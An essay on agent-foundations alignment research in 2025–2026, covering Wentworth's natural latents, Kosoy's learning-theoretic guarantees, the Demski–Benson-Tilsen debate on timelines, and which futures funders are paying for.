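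## Which futures do today's agent-foundations researchers and funders count on?

When MIRI parted with its theorists in 2024, agent-foundations research moved to a few small groups and to individuals living on grants. These researchers disagree about the future roughly as much as people outside the field do. Abram Demski leans towards short timelines. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote "Logical Induction", works almost entirely on plans that need decades. John Wentworth has argued for years that timelines hardly affect what he should do next.

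### Concepts that different minds share

Wentworth works with David Lorell and has published a version of his alignment plan near the end of each year since 2021. Wentworth (2025) summarizes the plan in *The Plan − 2025 Update*. Researchers first clear up their confusion about agency and abstraction, until they can reliably read the concepts inside a neural network. Then they look through an AI's concepts for one that would make a good goal, and make the AI's planning aim at it. He calls this last step retargeting the search.

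Most of Wentworth's research is on natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds in the same environment will end up using the same concepts. One of his examples is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time nobody can predict the gas better than someone who knows only its energy, volume and number of molecules. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, since neither can know the starting conditions perfectly. Both will therefore find something like temperature a useful concept. Wentworth hopes that many everyday concepts are natural in the same way.

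He and Lorell made this precise with what they call natural latents. A summary of a system is a natural latent for two separate parts, such as two distant regions of the gas, if it meets two conditions. Anyone can work it out from either part alone, and once they know it, learning about one part doesn't help them predict the other. Temperature approximately meets both conditions.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the gas but summarise it in their own ways. Alice's summary $\Lambda_A$ accounts for everything the two parts have in common, and Bob can get his summary $\Lambda_B$ from either part. Then

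$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda_A \quad\text{and}\quad \Lambda_B = f(X_1) = g(X_2) \quad\text{imply}\quad \Lambda_B = h(\Lambda_A).$$

The proof is short. Once Alice's summary is known, $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are independent, because the two parts are. But they are also always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So Alice's summary fixes Bob's. If both summaries meet both conditions, Alice and Bob can each translate the other's concept into their own, whatever their minds are like. Put a person in Alice's place and an AI in Bob's, and this is the step from theorem to safer system that Wentworth is counting on. (Real systems meet the conditions only approximately, and coping with approximation was the main advance of natural latents over his earlier mathematics.)

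Wentworth wants mathematical definitions because looser ones tend to fail when someone optimizes for them. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) gives the example of engineers trying to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. Reducing the correlation between the radio signal and the secrets to zero isn't enough, because a clever eavesdropper can still recover the secrets from subtler statistics. Reducing the mutual information to zero does prevent this, because mutual information covers everything one signal reveals about another. He also claims that engineering works well in exactly those fields that already have a solid theory, but this seems inconsistent with the history of steam boilers.

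He has estimated a roughly 10% chance that developers will succeed without such a theory, by rewarding good behavior and fixing problems as they come up. He thinks this could work largely because of the natural abstraction hypothesis. If trained networks already share people's concepts, much less training is needed to point them at what people want. So the hypothesis that would make his theory apply to deep learning would also make the theory less necessary.

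Critics of the 2025 update doubt that the plan would work even if the mathematics did. One thinks that concepts like love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so an AI might not find them natural. Another can't see how anyone would retarget a whole mind. People take up small tasks easily, so it seems possible to edit a person to work on the Riemann hypothesis for ten minutes. But if the edit were meant to make her devote her life to proving it, and then to printing the proof on every planet in the galaxy, her habits, principles and attachments would soon reassert themselves. An AI's values may be just as scattered. Today's AI agents accept almost any task from a user, but that is like the ten-minute edit and is little evidence that anyone could retarget an AI for life.

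Research on natural abstractions has produced few practical results. In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that theory had gone considerably faster than he expected and practice slightly slower, which he flagged as a possible sign that the theory was losing touch with reality. Attempts to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, had basically failed, though a limited version had worked on a small image-generating network. He and Lorell later spent three to four months on an image editor meant to let users change things like the position of one person's head by adjusting natural latents inside a network. It didn't work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they called the project a pretty major mistake. In 2025 they turned mainly to looking for the next piece of theory. The theory of natural latents describes what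 information a mind needs to pass around, but not how the mind will represent it or what laws connect the high-level quantities.

### Wentworth's dates

In 2021 Wentworth's median estimate for AGI was 10 to 15 years away, and he gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time. He said he would change strategy only when about 18–24 months remained, the time he thought he would need to put together something usable from the best understanding available. A year later he thought deep learning was about one transformer-sized advance short of human-level AI, and he put 20–30% on timelines of around five years.

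In late 2024, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. If such models could soon improve themselves across the board, he expected AGI in two or three years. He thought it more likely that the excitement was overblown and AGI was about ten years away. In that case, he expected that an AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, would probably come within a year or so. His odds of a good outcome had fallen below 50%, less because of timelines than because he had largely given up hope that the rest of the alignment field would settle on a shared approach and speed up progress. He and Lorell reckoned they would have to become three or four times as productive to be roughly on track.

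The winter hadn't come by late 2026, and the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 fits the faster of his two futures. If that forecast is right, his 2021 threshold for changing strategy has already passed. But his 2025 update gives a different rule, to stay with the foundations "until very late in the game". On short timelines, people would have to hand some of the work to AI, and he expects their own understanding to limit how well they could tell real progress from slop. His plan therefore depends less on having enough time than a plan to finish the theory would. It also rests on a new assumption that people with a partial theory judge an AI's alignment research noticeably better than people without one, which seems plausible but needs testing.

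### Guarantees for agents that learn

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which she set out in 2018 and updated in 2023, begins from the mathematics of learning. An agent that has to discover how its environment works will usually earn less reward than one that knew from the start. Learning theorists call the shortfall regret:

$$\text{regret}(T) = (\text{best expected reward over } T \text{ steps}) - (\text{the agent's expected reward}).$$

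A good guarantee shows that regret grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Most such guarantees assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, an assumption that people worried about advanced AI don't want to make.

Suppose one of two identical buttons pays a dollar per press and the other destroys the agent. Over $T$ rounds, an agent that picks a button at random and sticks with it loses everything half the time, so its expected regret is $T/2$. An agent that presses neither loses all $T$ dollars. No learning method does better than $T/2$, because the only way to find the fatal button is to press it. In "Delegative Reinforcement Learning" (2019), Kosoy proved that an agent can get around this by occasionally handing a choice to an adviser who avoids the traps and sometimes picks the best action. In the button example, the agent would need to see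 the adviser press only once.

This theorem is already close to a safety measure, since it gives conditions under which a little human supervision is enough. But the conditions are strict. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the adviser has to recognise the traps, which people might fail to do in a world that a very capable AI is changing. Her work on infra-Bayesianism extends this type of guarantee to worlds that the agent can't fully model. She has also worked on how an AI could infer what a person wants by treating the person as an agent and looking for the goal that best explains their behavior.

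Her agenda doesn't depend on a particular AI timeline, because extra years can only let people move to plans she ranks higher. It depends more on the paradigm. To get the full benefit, developers would have to build AI with an algorithm backed by a proof, or at least one that closely resembles it. Theorists would have to show that deep learning qualifies or persuade companies to use something else.

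### Even odds by 2029?

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski about how soon AI will be able to improve itself without limit. Benson-Tilsen reports that Demski sees about a 50% chance of this by 2029. Demski admits that his view has tended to follow whoever he talked to last. His median estimate was decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, and less than ten years away after talking with Daniel Kokotajlo.

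Demski has moved towards shorter timelines because AI companies changed their methods when the old ones ran into limits. ChatGPT added training on human ratings in 2022, and in 2024 o1 added training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Benson-Tilsen's side could reply that Demski has an answer for each known weakness of language models but no reason to think the list of weaknesses is complete. Demski thinks an incomplete list matters much less for capabilities than for safety, because someone trying to make AI more capable can keep trying until the money runs out, while a safety researcher who overlooks one fatal problem gets no second attempt. To start an intelligence explosion, AI also needs only the human abilities that AI research requires.

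Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, with rich feedback on how well each design worked, and people have found few so far. He also distinguishes forming a concept from copying one. A child mostly works out for herself what a chair is and learns the word later, whereas he thinks language models copy concepts that people have already formed. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he advises people to also work for worlds where AGI comes in 20 or 50 years. He expects AGI to require a series of significant ideas, many of which depend on earlier ones, and claims, though "not super strongly", that some are still missing.

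When they wrote, Demski and Benson-Tilsen both thought language models did badly on new problems. In Demski's experience, a model asked to prove a new theorem usually included a step that assumed the conclusion. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts have made that evidence out of date. They are also some evidence against Benson-Tilsen's argument, which relied on models' poor performance at novel tasks. They are weaker evidence against his point about ideas, because most of the problems in the manuscripts came with their concepts already defined.

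Benson-Tilsen isn't optimistic about theory either. He has compared solving alignment to getting to the Moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this comparison, most agent-foundations research is like Greek mathematics, which is healthy for a civilisation to have and eventually leads to calculus, but takes a very long time. He knows of no approach that would solve alignment within 50 years, so he works on making people more intelligent and has raised money for this through the Berkeley Genomics Project. Yudkowsky and Soares now recommend something similar. Benson-Tilsen says that many leaders in AI safety rank making people more intelligent second or third, after stopping AI and at least trying to solve alignment.

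In the 2025 discussion of Wei Dai's retrospective, Benson-Tilsen wrote that nearly all his work would take several decades to produce results. He said this makes him look very confident of long timelines, but he isn't. One person can seriously pursue only one or two things, and he thinks the field as a whole puts too much into plans for AGI within ten years, so he chooses work that the field neglects. That is coherent, and it reverses Cotton-Barratt's argument for giving early dangers extra attention. Benson-Tilsen thinks early dangers already get more than their share, and that some work on later dangers has to start now because enhanced children would take decades to grow up.

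The plan still depends on having those decades. In the thread under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a respondent doubted that people would use them well. He considered selecting embryos for good judgement as well as intelligence, but the science for that doesn't exist yet. Even if it did, he saw no reason to expect parents to produce more careful truth-seekers than future heads of AI companies. Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody should build AGI, so he would presumably prefer the halt too.

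Garrabrant has said less about dates than about how incomplete the plan is. In 2021 he endorsed Wentworth's research and considered it close to his own. He thought they probably disagreed about what should happen once people were less confused about agency, but that neither had yet written that part of his plan.

| Programme | Time assumed | Paradigm assumed | Route to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction (Wentworth, Lorell) | About ten years, or two to three with AI doing part of the work | Any method, provided different minds share concepts | Read an AI's concepts, then replace its goal |
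| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy) | No single date; more time allows a better plan | An algorithm with guarantees, or one close to it | Prove that an agent learns safely, then build it |
| Agency and concepts (Demski, Garrabrant) | Demski: about even odds of self-improving AI by 2029 | Demski: deep learning with further changes may be enough | Clear up confusion first; later steps unwritten in 2021 |
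| Human intelligence amplification (Benson-Tilsen) | Several decades, without confidence in getting them | AGI probably still needs new ideas | Smarter people work out alignment |

None of these plans involves people finishing a theory by 2027. Wentworth can accept an early date because he expects a partial theory to be useful, and Kosoy can because a worse plan is better than none. Benson-Tilsen's plan has no such fallback, so if Demski is right about 2029, it fails completely unless somebody stops AI development first.

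They also disagree about whether a pause might come by itself. Wentworth thought in 2024 that an AI winter was likely if the new models disappointed. Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect a large one, despite his longer timelines, because AI is already useful enough to keep many people working on whatever it still can't do. Events since 2024 fit Benson-Tilsen's view better.

### Which futures are funders paying for?

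Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, thinks agent foundations is most useful in two kinds of world. In one, an AGI winter gives people time for highly reliable agent design. In the other, developers build a first generation of AI systems aligned well enough to do alignment research, governments ban anything smarter, and those systems work out how to align a superintelligence. Existing theory would help the people in charge direct these systems and judge their answers.

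The first of these looks unlikely at the moment, and it would create a problem that Kidd's list leaves out. Wentworth has considered keeping his work on abstraction secret because it might help people build unaligned AGI. He decided publishing was better, given how opaque present networks are, but he could easily imagine changing his mind in another AI winter, the future that would leave the most time for theory.

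A commenter who discussed the list with Kidd found the second world the most persuasive argument for agent foundations, but wasn't sure it justified working on the theory now. If a moratorium would suddenly provide more time, researchers could wait until they knew they had it. The risk that researchers who leave won't come back counts against waiting. The commenter also worried that training human judges in advance might not help much, depending on what the AI systems produce. A trained theorist can follow the systems' work for a long way if it mostly fills in details around concepts that people already have, but may soon understand no more than anyone else if each new concept builds on another new one. This worry also applies to Wentworth's plan for short timelines.

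Governments fund theory, though mostly not this kind. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million to award in grants of up to £1 million. It invites proposals from complexity theory, learning theory, game theory and cryptography, among other fields. Much of the institute's own theoretical work is on how people could oversee AI systems that know more than they do, for instance by having two systems argue in front of a human judge. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which is part of the Guaranteed Safe AI approach. Both programmes rest mainly on the assumptions that capable AI is coming and that mathematics can help people check what it does. Neither depends on an AI winter or a theory of idealised agents. Kosoy's guarantees are closer to this work than Benson-Tilsen's plans are.

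At £100,000 a year per researcher, £15 million pays for 150 person-years. That is more than all the serial work in Soares's toy model, though money wouldn't speed up that work.

Support for human intelligence amplification seems harder to get from large funders. Benson-Tilsen asked a couple of people at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whether he should apply to make grants in that area, and got no reply. He took this as a reason not to apply, though it is weak evidence about the funder's priorities.

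Very few people do this research. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of technical safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time equivalents work on the topic. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, so even ten would be under 2% of the total. Garrabrant estimated that MIRI had, on average, about four agent-foundations researchers whose work the public could follow over the decade before 2021. He therefore considered MIRI's slow progress only modest evidence against Wentworth's chances, about as strong as if MIRI had been doing Wentworth's research for half as long.

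These numbers are well below forty people, the point after which more recruits no longer make the work finish sooner in Soares's model. Wentworth's experience also suggests that a good recruit can help a great deal. He estimated that working with Lorell had made him about three times as productive, and that he would need roughly another threefold gain to be on track.
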